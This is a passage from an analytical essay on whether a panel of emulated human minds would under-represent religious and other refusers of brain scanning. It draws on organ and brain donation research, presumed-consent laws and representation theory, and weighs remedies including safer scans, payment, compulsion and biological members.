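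Singapore is a useful comparison because it has several large religious and ethnic groups under one law. Muthiah, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *A Multiethnic Asian Perspective of Presumed Consent for Organ Donation*, interviewed 799 people on a public housing estate. Of these, 68% of Malay respondents and 86% of Chinese respondents were willing to donate, so Malay respondents' relative acceptance was 0.79. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Malay respondents had about a third of the odds of Chinese respondents of being willing, which does not mean they were a third as likely to be willing.

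When very few people accept a request, the odds ratio between two groups is almost the same as the ratio of their acceptance rates. If the Singapore odds ratio applied to a brain scan that 1% of Chinese people accepted, about 0.33% of Malay people would accept it, though the odds ratio might differ for such a different request.

Religion alone may not explain the Malay result. Nearly all Malay Singaporeans are Muslim. If all 56 Malay respondents were, the survey also included 13 Muslims from other ethnic groups, all of whom were willing to donate. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, especially as nearly two-thirds of the households approached declined to take part.

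### The 2019 fatwa

In June 2019 Mohammed Zubair Butt, a British Muslim scholar, published a fatwa, or religious legal opinion, concluding that Muslims may donate organs under certain conditions. If Muslim families had been refusing mainly because they were unsure what Islamic law allowed, we would expect more of them to have agreed to donation afterwards.

There's no sign of this in the national figures. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, analysed deaths in English intensive care units from 2014 to September 2021, a period that ended more than two years after the fatwa. Asian patients' odds of becoming donors were about 0.31 times those of white patients, after adjustment for age, sex and the reason they were in intensive care. The researchers found no detectable change in the effect of ethnicity over the period. Asian families'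 consent rate stayed between 32% and 34% from 2021/22 to 2024/25.

These figures are a poor test of the fatwa, because they don't separate Muslims from other Asians, and the pandemic began nine months after it appeared. Muslims were also hearing other messages. McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England* (2024) describes misinformation campaigns that urged people from some ethnic minorities to register a refusal. The fatwa might still have persuaded some people or prevented a fall in consent. But a council of Muslim jurists in Britain had already approved donation in 1995, so the people most open to persuasion may have changed their minds long before the fatwa.

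Singapore's government went further and backed a religious ruling with a change in the law. The law originally presumed that everyone except Muslims consented to donate their organs. In 2008, after the country's official fatwa committee agreed, the government extended this presumption to Muslims. In a survey nine years later, two-thirds of the Malay respondents were willing to donate, but we can't tell how much the ruling contributed without an earlier survey for comparison.

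Even a ruling that convinced every Muslim to donate organs might not lead them to agree to a brain scan. Jurists who permit transplants usually reason that the need to save a life outweighs the duty to leave a body alone. They could accept that argument for a patient with kidney failure but reject it for a scan used to form a panel that discusses humanity's values.

### Presumed consent

Under presumed consent, the law treats people as willing to donate unless they have said otherwise. Wales adopted it in December 2015 and England in May 2020. Both chose a "soft" version, in which doctors still consult the family and don't go ahead without its support. Presuming consent to a brain scan would be wrong, but these laws are a good test of whether people who say nothing are willing.

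Consent in Wales rose after the change, but O'Neill and colleagues note that it also rose in England and Scotland, which still had the old system. A study that followed Wales for 33 months concluded that the law had helped, but any benefit is hard to see now. Between spring 2019 and spring 2023, the Welsh consent rate fell from 63.6% to 56.3%, a larger drop than in England or Scotland, though Wales has so few cases that its rate fluctuates a lot.

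In England, the family consent rate fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. McLaughlin and colleagues think it very unlikely that the law caused the initial decline, because it took effect during the pandemic and consent fell in the rest of Britain too. The law also doesn't seem to have raised support for donation in principle, which stayed at about 80%. Support was about 20 points lower among ethnic minorities.

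Some people responded to the new law by registering a refusal to donate. Registered refusals rose from 2% of England's population to 4%. In the year to March 2021, people of Pakistani origin registered 32,717 refusals across the UK, almost five times as many as in 2024/25. Suspicion of the state may have contributed. According to *If I donate my organs it's a gift*, people in Wales worried before the change that it would increase government control, and similar fears helped bring about the repeal of presumed consent in Brazil.

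The Dutch version is more informative because the government asked every adult to choose. In January 2026, 34% of people on the register had said yes, 31% had said no, 11% had left the decision to their family or a chosen person, and 24% had never answered. The register records those who never answered as having "no objection".

Jansen and colleagues also studied patients who died in intensive care and could have become donors. Between 2017 and 2025, the share with no registered decision fell from 52% to 6%. The share who had said yes rose by about five percentage points, while the share who had said no rose by 23, from 16% to 39%. Refusals were already increasing before the law changed, but asking everyone seems to have revealed far more refusal than willingness. In Cleveland, by contrast, repeated conversations about brain donation led to about two acceptances for every refusal.

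Among all potential donors, consent went from 33.8% before the Dutch law to 35.8% after it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Family consent rose more, from 42% in 2019 to 60% in 2021, largely because staff no longer had to ask many of the families of people who had registered a refusal. An organiser could make the acceptance rate for a brain scan look better in the same way, by inviting only people who hadn't already objected.

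### When families overrule the dead

Families often refuse to donate a relative's organs when the relative never said what they wanted. In 2025/26, presumed consent applied to 1,092 patients across the UK, and families refused in 602 of those cases. Another 167 families overruled a relative who had registered as a donor or told people they wanted to be one.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) gives a consent rate of 86.5% for patients who had said yes to donation and 48.2% for those whose consent the law presumed. Part of this gap must come from who registers, since people who register probably have more supportive families. But it's also easier for a family to honour a decision they know about than to guess what the patient wanted.

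McLaughlin and colleagues found that most families still believed the decision was theirs and didn't regard presumed consent as a genuine choice by the person who had died. They were more likely to ask whether their relative would have wanted the surgery than whether their relative would have wanted to save lives. Some ethnic minority families make such decisions together or leave them to a senior relative, so a law built around individual choice makes little sense to them.

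People are also less likely to agree on a relative's behalf once they picture the situation. In Singapore, 81% said they would let doctors take a relative's organs, but 65% agreed after hearing a realistic description of the request. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, the odds of agreeing in that situation were one-fifth as high for widowed respondents as for single ones. Only 20 respondents were widowed, but widowed people are the most likely to have made medical decisions for someone who was dying.

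If families overruled volunteers for a scan after natural death as often as they overrule willing organ donors, about one volunteer in seven would not be scanned. The real figure would probably be higher, because relatives know that a patient may die if they refuse organ donation, whereas refusing a scan would only leave a seat on a panel for someone else. They might also dread an emulation that remembers them.

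### Asking families differently

When a specialist nurse took part in the conversation, 63% of families agreed to donation in 2024/25, compared with 9% when no specialist was there. This gap may overstate how many refusers better conversations could persuade. Some of the 239 conversations without a specialist were only to confirm a refusal that the patient had registered, and in others the family had already said no. Excluding both kinds raises the rate without a specialist only to about 11%, but the remaining conversations may still have been different, for example more rushed.

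A British randomised trial called ACRE, published in 2009, was a fairer test. It assigned the families of 201 patients either to the usual approach by a hospital's own doctors or to a joint approach with a donation specialist. Consent was 62% with the usual approach and 57% with the joint one, so the specialist made no detectable difference. Training has changed since then. Specialists have attended a steady proportion of conversations with families since 2020/21, 92% in the latest year, but consent has kept falling.

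Spain leads the world in deceased donation and is often held up as a model. McLaughlin and colleagues report that Spanish families are as involved as English ones, but that the forms are simpler and the process is shorter. English staff focus on finding out the patient's last known decision, whereas Spanish staff also ask whether the patient was generally willing to help others. That seems a sensible question, but we can't tell how much it contributes to Spain's higher donation rate, because Spain also differs from England in its hospitals, its religious traditions and the age of its donors.

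*Assessing the influence of affective attitudes, demography and blood donor status* describes four common feelings about organ donation: that the body should stay whole, that doctors might let donors die, that the idea is disgusting, and that signing up brings bad luck. In earlier experiments, people became less willing to donate after researchers asked them to think about such feelings. To get informed consent, the organisers of a brain scan would have to discuss all of these except perhaps the last.

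### How many refusals are conditional

Boadu and colleagues used survey answers to divide adults in England into four groups. About 24% were supportive of donating, 46% were uncommitted, 22% were unengaged and 9% were unsupportive. McLaughlin and colleagues expect the supportive and unsupportive groups to keep their views whatever anyone does. On this estimate, firm refusers are a small minority, and about two-thirds of people have no settled position. Unless the Netherlands is very different from England, the 31% of Dutch people who registered a refusal must include many who would have been undecided in a survey.

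The reasons families gave suggest that conditional refusal is more common in some groups than in others. Some families refuse for practical reasons: the process takes too long, they are unsure of the patient's wishes or divided among themselves, they want to stay with the body or avoid delaying the funeral, they doubt the organs will be usable, or they don't understand the tests for brain death. Better organisation or earlier conversations could in principle address all of these reasons, which account for about 35% of white families' refusals but only 16% of Asian families' and 15% of Black families'.

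If the service had solved all of these practical problems over the five years, and every family who cited them had agreed, consent would have been 78% among white families, 44% among Asian families and 41% among Black families. Asian families' relative acceptance would have risen only from 0.49 to 0.56. Resolving only the religious and cultural objections would have raised it to 0.78, but neither the fatwa nor presumed consent has had a measurable effect on those objections.

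## Which worldviews would be missing, and whether it would change the outcome

There are no data on how many Catholics or Buddhists would accept a brain scan. But the make-up of the pool depends only on how many people hold each worldview and how often they accept compared with everyone else. Donation studies give a rough idea of these relative acceptance rates, so we can estimate what the pool would look like if people responded to the organisers as others have responded to brain banks, medical schools and transplant services.

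### From relative acceptance to pool share

Suppose a share s of the population holds some worldview, and its holders accept r times as often as everyone else. Then

share of the pool = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

The table applies the formula to a worldview that half the population holds. Three of its ratios come from the studies of brain and body donation described earlier. The fourth comes from *Moral identity internalization and symbolization in relation to body donation willingness*, a survey of 2,327 health students in China. Only 93 of them were religious, and 11 of those (12%) would leave their bodies to science, compared with 549 of the other 2,234 (25%).

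| Relative acceptance | Where the ratio comes from | Pool share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Italian believers and nonbelievers, asked to leave their bodies (Puci and colleagues) | 44% |
| 0.65 | older Black and White Americans, asked to leave their brains (Toro and colleagues) | 39% |
| 0.48 | religious and non-religious Chinese students, asked to leave their bodies | 32% |
| 0.19 | adults in Ghana and Nigeria, asked to leave their brains (Singh and colleagues) | 16% |

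These are scenarios, not forecasts, and some of the ratios fit the question badly. The figure of 0.65 compares races rather than worldviews, so it reflects distrust and many other things besides belief. Singh and colleagues had no comparison group, so 0.19 is correct only if everyone else would say yes. If only half would, the ratio is 0.38.

Small groups lose a larger fraction of their share than large ones, because when a large group refuses, the whole pool shrinks, which partly offsets the loss in its share. At a ratio of 0.19, a worldview that starts with half the population keeps about a third of its share, while one that starts with 5% keeps only a fifth and ends up with 1% of the pool.

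### Harder requests widen the gap

The ratio of 0.80 is only limited reassurance, because most of the Italians were willing to donate. The same gap in attitudes produces a much lower ratio when few people accept.

A Polish survey shows this within a single question. Domaradzki and Walkowiak (2023), in *When Biobanks Meet Religion*, asked 1,500 students at a medical university whether Poland should set up a biobank, which stores human tissue for research. Among students whose religion guided their decisions, 77% said yes, compared with 90% of the others, a ratio of 0.85. For "definitely yes" answers alone, the figures are 30% and 49%, a ratio of 0.62.

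If willingness follows a bell curve, religious students were about half a standard deviation less willing than the rest in both Polish comparisons, as in Italy. The gap in China is about the same size, even though the ratio is only 0.48, because students there were much less willing overall. Some of this agreement must be luck, since a few more willing students among the 93 in China would have changed the result a lot. All three groups were also mostly studying medicine or health. Still, this is the closest to a consistent finding about belief in all this research.

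If only 1% of non-religious people accepted a scan, the Italian gap would imply that religious people accepted at about 0.23 times that rate. A religious worldview held by half the population would then make up 19% of the pool, rather than 44%.

### The world's religions

*How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) estimates from more than 2,700 censuses and surveys that about 76% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020 and 24% did not. If religious people accepted a brain scan 0.80 times as often as others, they would make up 71% of the pool, and at a ratio of 0.23, 42%.

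Treating all religions alike is crude, though. Buddhists, Hindus and Muslims differed considerably in Malaysia, according to *The Influence of Socioeconomic and Demographic Variables on Willingness to Donate*, which reports that 54%, 46% and 28% respectively agreed to donate their organs after death. (The figures don't fit together very well. Only 36% of Chinese Malaysians agreed, although hardly any of them are Muslim and every other religion came out at 46% or more.)

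The next table uses the Italian ratio for Christians and the Malaysian ratios for Muslims and Hindus. We assume that everyone else accepts as often as people with no religion. To find each group's share of the pool, we multiply its share of the population by its ratio, then divide by the sum of these products for all groups. In the "hard request" columns, we keep the same gaps in attitude but assume that only 1% of people with no religion accept.

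| Group | Share of world | Ratio, donation | Share of pool | Ratio, hard request | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 29% | 0.80 | 29% | 0.23 | 13% |
| Muslims | 26% | 0.52 | 17% | 0.13 | 7% |
| Hindus | 15% | 0.85 | 16% | 0.58 | 18% |
| Buddhists, Jews and others | 7% | 1 | 8% | 1 | 13% |
| No religion | 24% | 1 | 30% | 1 | 49% |

Christians are less willing than people with no religion, but they keep their share in the donation scenario because they are as willing as the average person in the world. In the hard scenario, Christians and Muslims together fall from more than half of the world's population to a fifth of the pool, and people with no religion make up almost half of the pool.

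No single figure in the table is very reliable. The table combines an Italian medical school with a Malaysian survey about a different kind of donation, and it probably overstates how many Buddhists would agree, since some would object to how soon after death a scan must start. Hackett and colleagues note that some people with no religion hold spiritual beliefs, and their counts include children, whom the organisers presumably wouldn't invite. But the order of the groups matters less than the size of the change between the two scenarios. How hard people find the request could affect the panel more than our choice of donation study.

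### What could make the skew larger or smaller

Most of the differences between donation and emulation suggest that emulation would produce a larger skew. Most religious traditions would rule out a living scan because it is fatal. The purpose of the research also matters. Domaradzki and Walkowiak found that religious students were less willing than others to donate to every kind of research listed, but the gap was smallest for cancer research and largest for reproductive cloning, which is closer to emulation. Scientific progress was the main motive for 75% of the less religious students and 63% of the religious ones, and the religious students were twice as likely to mention benefits to their family or themselves. The panel would offer very few such benefits.

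The emulation might also run for centuries, whereas a dissected brain is eventually buried or cremated. *‘It’s like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men’* reports interviews with people who planned to opt out of organ donation. One of them, called Victoria in the paper, said, "When I die I want all of me to die". She was objecting to a part of her body living on in somebody else, and she would probably not feel better about a copy of her whole mind living on.

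Who refused would depend heavily on who sent the invitation. If it came from an American technology company or the Chinese government, people would refuse partly along national and political lines, and the missing worldviews might not be religious at all. The donation ratios don't include this effect, because people are rarely asked to donate their brains to a foreign government.

The skew could also be smaller, because members of the panel might gain more influence over the future than any elected politician. A religious leader who saw that believers were going to be badly outnumbered might urge them to accept as a duty. The chance to influence the future would appeal even to someone who thought the emulation would be a mere copy, provided they expected the copy to argue as they would. It wouldn't appeal to people who think the project itself is wrong. It might also attract ambitious people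 of every faith, so the panel would have a better mix of religions but too many ambitious people.

A longer life is another attraction, but only for people who believe they would survive uploading. Advertising it would bring in few people who don't believe this, so it could make the pool larger but more skewed.

Fear of death might narrow the gap in refusal rates between religious and nonreligious people. If they think being scanned alive would kill them, atheists expect to lose everything, while believers may expect an afterlife. But the believers' religion probably forbids choosing to die, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

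Some people would refuse a brain scan on any terms. In *Willing to Donate?*, 27 of 505 people surveyed (5%) were unwilling to support organ donation in any of the situations described. They mentioned religion, keeping the body whole, and not knowing what the dead person had wanted. If one person in 20 opposes a donation that saves lives, the share who would refuse every kind of brain scan must be larger, possibly several times larger.

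### Who would take the empty seats

An Australian survey about brain donation mostly attracted people who already supported organ donation. For *A Survey of Community Perceptions on Brain Donation for Research* (2025), Sweeney, Rush and colleagues advertised on Facebook and in newsletters for people who had not yet signed up to donate their brains. Of the 225 people they analysed, 75% said they were registered organ donors, compared with 36% of Australians. Registered donors were therefore about five times as likely as other people to respond, even though responding just meant filling in a form. Only 4% of respondents ruled out donating their brains. About two-thirds had been to university, and 31% called themselves religious.

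The same people might not go through with a scan. Most of Wisconsin's body donors had no degree, so education may affect who answers a questionnaire about donation more than it affects who donates.

Beliefs are probably a better guide than education to who would be missing. The uploading surveys suggest that science fiction fans, people who expect no afterlife and people who would harm one person to save several would be overrepresented. The effects of traits can also multiply. If being devout, distrusting institutions and having a family who would object each independently halved a person's chance of accepting, someone with all three would be an eighth as likely to accept as someone with none. Separate quotas for each trait could still miss people with all three, a combination that is ordinary in much of the world.

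### When the reason for refusing is on the agenda

Many of the reasons for refusing a scan raise questions that a panel on humanity's values would have to discuss. Similar questions come up even in ordinary organ donation. *How does the general public view posthumous organ donation?* reviews 24 interview and focus-group studies. Religious opposition came up in 23 of them and the wish to keep the body whole in 22. In six, participants talked about donation changing what death is. These are counts of studies, not people, but they show that being asked to donate organs can lead people to think about what a body is for and when somebody is really gone.

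| Reason for refusing | Question for the panel | Likely view of those who accept |
|---|---|---|
| software can't be a person | Do digital minds matter morally? | yes |
| the body should stay whole | Does having a human body have value in itself? | not much |
| the scan would kill me | What is death, and should people try to end it? | the death of the body needn't be the end |
| only God should give or restore life | How far may people remake human nature? | quite far |
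| nobody should have this much power | Should a small group settle humanity's values? | yes, with safeguards |

The last column is inferred from these people's decision to accept a scan. Some would accept despite holding the opposite view, out of duty or curiosity, or because they were dying anyway. But a panel of people who accepted would probably agree on most of these questions before deliberating.

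Philosophers who expect uploading to kill outnumber those who expect survival by about two to one. Suppose the first group accepted a living scan a tenth as often as the second, though that figure is a guess. The pool would then start the debate with five people who expected survival for every one who didn't.

American courts have long faced a similar problem in trials where the death penalty is possible, because judges remove potential jurors whose opposition to it would stop them from following the law. In 1984 Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Phoebe Ellsworth showed a filmed murder trial to nearly 300 adults. Roughly three-quarters of those eligible to serve on such a jury voted to convict, compared with about half of those whom a judge would have removed. Excluding people for their views on punishment therefore affected the verdict, even though guilt was a separate question. An emulated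 panel would often be deliberating on the same questions that had led people to refuse a scan.

More discussion wouldn't necessarily make up for the missing worldviews. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) cites Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to move further in that direction after talking to each other. The conservative and neutral members of Ireland's abortion assembly moved towards the majority in a few months, and emulated deliberators would have centuries. People who argue for that long might eventually escape their starting assumptions, but no experiment has lasted long enough to tell. Running the discussion again in a different order wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same people would bring the same assumptions each time.

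Emulation also creates a conflict of interest that no selection method can remove. Even a sceptic would wake up as software, with a stake in concluding that software matters. If that sceptic changed their mind, the organisers couldn't easily tell whether the sceptic had learned something about digital minds or was defending their own interests.

### When absence would change the answer

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 35% of religious people and 70% of non-religious people think digital minds should have the same rights as biological ones. Worldwide, 43% would agree. If religious people accepted the scan 0.80 times as often as others, 45% of the pool would agree, and the majority would still be against. At a ratio of 0.23, 55% would agree, and the panel would reach the opposite conclusion from a vote of all humanity. The majority changes once the ratio falls below about 0.43.

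The majority could change at a higher ratio, because the religious people who accepted probably wouldn't be typical of their religions.

The missing worldviews wouldn't change the answer to many other questions, either because the worldviews agree, because one answer has a large enough majority, as in Ireland, or because the panel can settle the question by calculation or by checking facts. The danger is greatest on close questions about minds, bodies and death, which are among the questions people most want a long reflection to answer. Mistakes on these questions would also be the hardest to reverse. For example, nobody could easily switch off a trillion digital people after deciding that they shouldn't have been created.

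All of this takes the public's present opinion as the standard. A defender of the panel could object that it is meant to improve on that opinion rather than copy it, and that abolitionists were once a minority too. That's fair, but a panel can only claim to have improved on a view if it has considered that view properly, which raises the question of whether the panel needs members who hold it.

### Whether arguments need people who believe them

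Dryzek and Niemeyer think democracies should sometimes represent discourses instead of people. They use "discourse" to mean a shared way of making sense of a subject, with its own assumptions about what exists, who can act and what counts as common sense. A worldview is much the same thing on a larger scale.

They argue that decisions improve when people criticise them from every relevant direction, regardless of how many people subscribe to each discourse. Strict proportionality may do harm by giving a majority enough seats to drift towards an extreme. They also cite experiments in which the weight of a message depended more on how often people heard it than on how many speakers repeated it. On this account, a panel with one articulate opponent of scanning might do nearly as well as one with 20.

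Dryzek and Niemeyer's view of the self also helps the organisers. They hold that most people subscribe to several discourses at once, so someone who accepted a scan might have grown up with the idea that a body is a gift and still be moved by it. They even allow that a forum may benefit from a position that nobody in it holds. Their example is the Devil's Advocate, the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. They note that the Church named many more saints after Pope John Paul II abolished the post.

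John Stuart Mill, whom they cite in support of open criticism, had doubts about this kind of substitute. In *On Liberty* he insisted that to understand an opposing argument, people must hear it from those who believe it and will defend it as well as they can. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth offer some support for this, finding that groups think more widely when one member sincerely disagrees than when someone pretends to.

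The political theorist Anne Phillips made the best-known case for including members of excluded groups among representatives in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). She argued that it matters who puts ideas forward, because representatives have to deal with questions that nobody foresaw, and people from excluded groups are more likely to notice what is missing from the agenda and to press for it. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) argues that having members of a group speak for it has drawbacks, which are most worth accepting in four situations: when the group distrusts others, when its interests are not yet settled, when it has a history of political subordination, and when people doubt the institution's legitimacy.

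Refusers fit some of these conditions better than others. Many of them distrust the people asking. Subordination applies to Māori and Black Americans but hardly to Catholics in Italy. A panel that claimed to speak for humanity would start with very little legitimacy among people who had refused to join it. The condition about unsettled interests matters most, because no religion has a settled position on emulated minds. If the panel invented a new argument for merging individual minds into one after 200 years of its own time, the accepters could look up what rabbis and imams wrote about autopsies, but they would have to guess how a believer would answer the new argument.

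The case for presence may not extend to worldviews. Phillips and Mansbridge were writing mainly about women and racial minorities, whose members share experiences whatever their opinions. A belief about the soul looks more like an opinion, which someone who doesn't hold it could state. But for many people a religion is also a way of living, with fasts, funerals and obligations to relatives, and they may find it hard to put what they know into arguments. Dryzek and Niemeyer are probably right that a worldview doesn't need its exact share of seats to be heard. They are less convincing about worldviews with nobody present, particularly when the questions are new.

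Someone who believes that no one should become software can't join an emulated panel without giving up that belief or acting against it, whereas an opponent of a tax can sit on a tax commission and still oppose the tax.

### Whether refusers have waived their say

One could argue that people who refused the scan had their chance to take part, because the organisers invited everyone on equal terms. On this view, they have no more grounds for complaint than someone who chose not to vote in an election.

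Someone who understands the offer of a scan and has no objection to it, but would rather spend the time gardening, has arguably left the decision to others, as a non-voter does. But voting takes half an hour, and abstaining is a fair sign of consent only because taking part is so easy. If a town held all its public meetings on Saturdays, observant Jews who stayed away wouldn't have waived their say in how the town was run, because the town had chosen a day they couldn't accept.

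Political scientists often explain the absence of women and minorities from politics as a legacy of old laws. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo argue in *Exclusion by Design* that people also create exclusion through the way they design institutions now, a distinction that Mansbridge (2023) calls crucial in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*. Requiring a scan would be a similar design choice. If the organisers knew beforehand which worldviews would lead people to refuse, and still required a scan for membership, they couldn't treat the resulting exclusion as the refusers' own doing.

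The United States Supreme Court was less accommodating in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), which let judges keep removing committed opponents of the death penalty from capital juries. It reasoned partly that these jurors' attitude was within their own control, since they could serve if they set their beliefs aside and followed the law. An organiser might likewise say that only a belief stops a devout person from agreeing to be scanned. But a juror can return to the belief after the trial, whereas someone who sets aside the belief that scanning is death may not survive to do so.

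Refusing the invitation can also express a view. If a community declines because it thinks no panel should settle humanity's values, the organisers would badly misread it by recording it as having no opinion on that question.

None of this gives refusers a veto. If any group could stop the project by declining to take part, a small minority would control the future, just as a small panel would. People who refuse can reasonably expect others to hear and answer their objections, but not necessarily to abandon the project.

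The argument from waiver also leaves out the people who were never invited. If the organisers invited 100,000 of the world's roughly six billion adults, each invited person would represent about 60,000 adults. An invited person can give up their own seat, but not the interests of others who share their beliefs, or of children who will grow up with those beliefs. Those people haven't declined anything, yet a panel with no one who thinks as they do would still make decisions for them.

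## Ways to include refusers, with or without a scan

If people who refuse a scan keep their say over the future, the organisers have to find a way to give it to them. A remedy can fail by leaving their views out or by overriding their refusal, as forced scanning would. Some remedies avoid one of these failures only by causing the other.

### A safer offer

The simplest remedy is to offer a scan after natural death or, if it ever becomes possible, a harmless one. Either option should persuade some conditional refusers to take part, while leaving everyone free to refuse.

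The organisers could also let each person choose whether to be scanned now or at death. But suppose most people with worldview A choose a scan now, while the few with C who accept insist on waiting until they die. The members with A could then be any age, while most of those with C would be in their eighties. The seats for C would also fill only after decades, by which time the members with A would have deliberated for thousands of years of their own time.

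Even a completely safe scan wouldn't attract a cross-section of the public. Ordinary MRI research is fairly good evidence of this, because an MRI leaves the body intact and doesn't create an emulation. In Pennsylvania, researchers running a long-term study of older people asked 1,702 of them whether they would like a research brain scan, and 915 were interested. Those 915 were younger, healthier and better educated than the rest, more often male, and less likely to have dementia. All 1,702 had already joined a study, so the survey missed the people least interested in research.

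UK Biobank, a British health research project, invited about 9.2 million members of the general public aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part, according to *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017). That is close to the usual rate for a citizens' assembly. Participants were more likely than non-participants to be older, female and living in less deprived areas.

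UK Biobank participants were also healthier than the public. According to *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 9.3% of the eligible population in the census reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of participants. People in poor health therefore joined at about 0.45 times the rate of everyone else. This relative acceptance is lower than that of Italian believers asked to leave their bodies to science, even though UK Biobank asked only for a visit to an assessment centre.

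A second round of selection followed when UK Biobank began offering MRI scans to its members. Lyall, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank*, compared about 48,000 members who had been scanned with about 450,000 who hadn't. Those with scans had nearly twice the odds of holding a degree, did better on a reasoning test and were more often White British. Most of the differences were small, and some had nothing to do with willingness, since a pacemaker can rule out an MRI scan and only three centres were open. But they added to the differences that already existed between UK Biobank's members and the public.

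Scanning studies don't always show this pattern. *In Vivo Hippocampal Measurement and Memory* describes an Australian project that offered MRI scans to 656 randomly chosen members of an existing study. Of these, 503 accepted and 431 were scanned. The researchers found no difference in age, sex or years of education between those who had a scan and those who didn't. It probably helped that the acceptance rate was high and that everyone was in their forties.

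Statisticians can correct some of this bias. The Pennsylvania researchers knew a great deal about the people who weren't interested, so they could give more weight to the scanned people who resembled them. After this weighting, fewer brain regions seemed to be linked to cognitive impairment. Weighting UK Biobank to match the census closed more than four-fifths of the gap in average self-rated health. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* reports that nearly all the associations tested between characteristics in UK Biobank were biased, and that some reversed direction after weighting.

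The organisers of a panel could do the same for age, schooling and health. They would find this much harder for beliefs about the soul, which none of these studies compared. The MRI research therefore gives an idea of the skew that would remain if the scan were safe and nobody objected to being emulated. Any such objections would add to the skew.

### Payment and guarantees

Payment can help people who would like to take part but can't afford to. San Francisco raised pay from $15 to $100 a day for jurors with low and moderate incomes. Local News Matters (2023) reports that 84% of the jurors in the scheme said they couldn't have served without the money. They had a reason to praise the scheme, but their median household income was $38,000, so the claim is believable.

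Money would be less effective at recruiting people for a brain scan. Someone who signs up for a scan after death loses no wages, and someone who dies in a living scan can't spend the fee, though their family could. A large fee for a living scan would mostly tempt desperate people, whose consent would be doubtful. Like an advertising campaign, it could also make the pool less representative by persuading only people who were already fairly willing.

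The organisers could test for non-response bias by varying the fee at random, a method described in *Selection in Surveys* by Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues. If the people who accept only for a high fee think differently from those who accept for a low one, the sample's views depend on who is willing to join, and those who still refuse may differ too. When the researchers checked their own survey against official records, they found large differences in employment outcomes between people who took part and people who didn't. The method is less useful for learning about people who would refuse any fee, because none of them join the sample.

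An offer of money would insult some refusers. In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who considered the disputed issue sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced them. *What Sustains Wars* concludes more broadly that trying to buy off devoted fighters "could well backfire". Refusing a brain scan is very different from fighting a war, but the results suggest that a concession might work better than a fee. For example, the organisers could state in the panel's rules that they don't claim an emulation is the person it came from.

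Guarantees about the copy are more promising, because many people's objections concern what would happen to it. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) propose rules for computer models of a particular person's thinking. The rules would require separate permission for collecting the data, building the model, running simulations, letting the model act for the person, and sharing it with others, and would let people pause or retire their model. An invitation that followed these rules would let someone agree to one copy serving on one panel and nothing else.

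Somebody would have to enforce those terms after the volunteer's death. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), a paper on chatbots that imitate the dead, recommends giving control to the person's heirs or estate rather than to a commercial platform. Heirs would be a poor choice for an emulation because they might decide to switch it off when it wanted to go on living. The emulation would need rights of its own and an independent court to uphold them.

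*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), on AI duplicates of Holocaust survivors, discusses whether people can validly consent to being duplicated, or whether duplication is like slavery, which no one can validly agree to. Anyone who takes the second view will refuse, however good the guarantees are.

### Compulsory service

Many countries compel people to serve on juries, but this doesn't make the juries representative, so compelling people to serve on the panel might not make it representative either. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2022) found that people from mostly white, high-income neighbourhoods were substantially over-represented on juries in Harris County, Texas. A summons is legally compulsory, but people move house, ignore it or get excused.

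The mix of people called for jury duty varied from day to day more or less by chance, so the researchers could compare outcomes for similar defendants. Black defendants were convicted more often and received longer sentences when more jurors came from the over-represented neighbourhoods. The researchers estimate that equal representation would halve Black defendants' median sentence and cut their chance of a life sentence by 67%. This is much better evidence than anything from citizens' assemblies that a skewed panel makes different decisions. However, a jury decides one person's case in a few days and usually has to reach a unanimous decision.

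Even states that conscript soldiers often make exceptions for conscience. Britain's 1916 conscription law let men apply for exemption on moral or religious grounds. Most objectors accepted some other service, such as ambulance or farm work. More than a thousand "absolutists" refused anything that might help the war, and many went to prison. The organisers should expect a similar division among refusers, with some glad to help the panel in a way that didn't involve a scan and others wanting nothing to do with it.

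Forcing people to undergo a destructive scan would mean killing them. Courts won't make a man give bone marrow to save his dying cousin, so they could hardly justify making anyone give up their brain for a debate. A compulsory harmless scan is harder to rule out, since governments already make people fill in census forms and make some suspects give DNA. But unlike a census form or a DNA sample, a forced scan would be used to create someone who remembered refusing and who had to argue for centuries on behalf of the people who had ignored that refusal.

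Compulsory scanning might not restore the missing view either. The emulation could refuse to speak, or say whatever seemed most likely to get it released. A milder form of compulsion would be to scan everyone after death unless they had registered an objection, like presumed consent to organ donation. That would scan people who had never heard of the panel, and anyone with a firm objection could still opt out, so the same views would be missing.

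### Members who stay biological

People who refused the scan could join the panel as biological members, alongside emulations. This would respect their refusal and include both their beliefs and the way of life that goes with them. They could still fast, attend funerals and ask a teacher or a grandmother for advice.

The problem is speed. The table shows how much time would pass for the emulations while a biological member did something ordinary.

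| For the biological member | Emulations at 10 times natural speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| One week | 10 weeks | 2 years | 19 years |
| One year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

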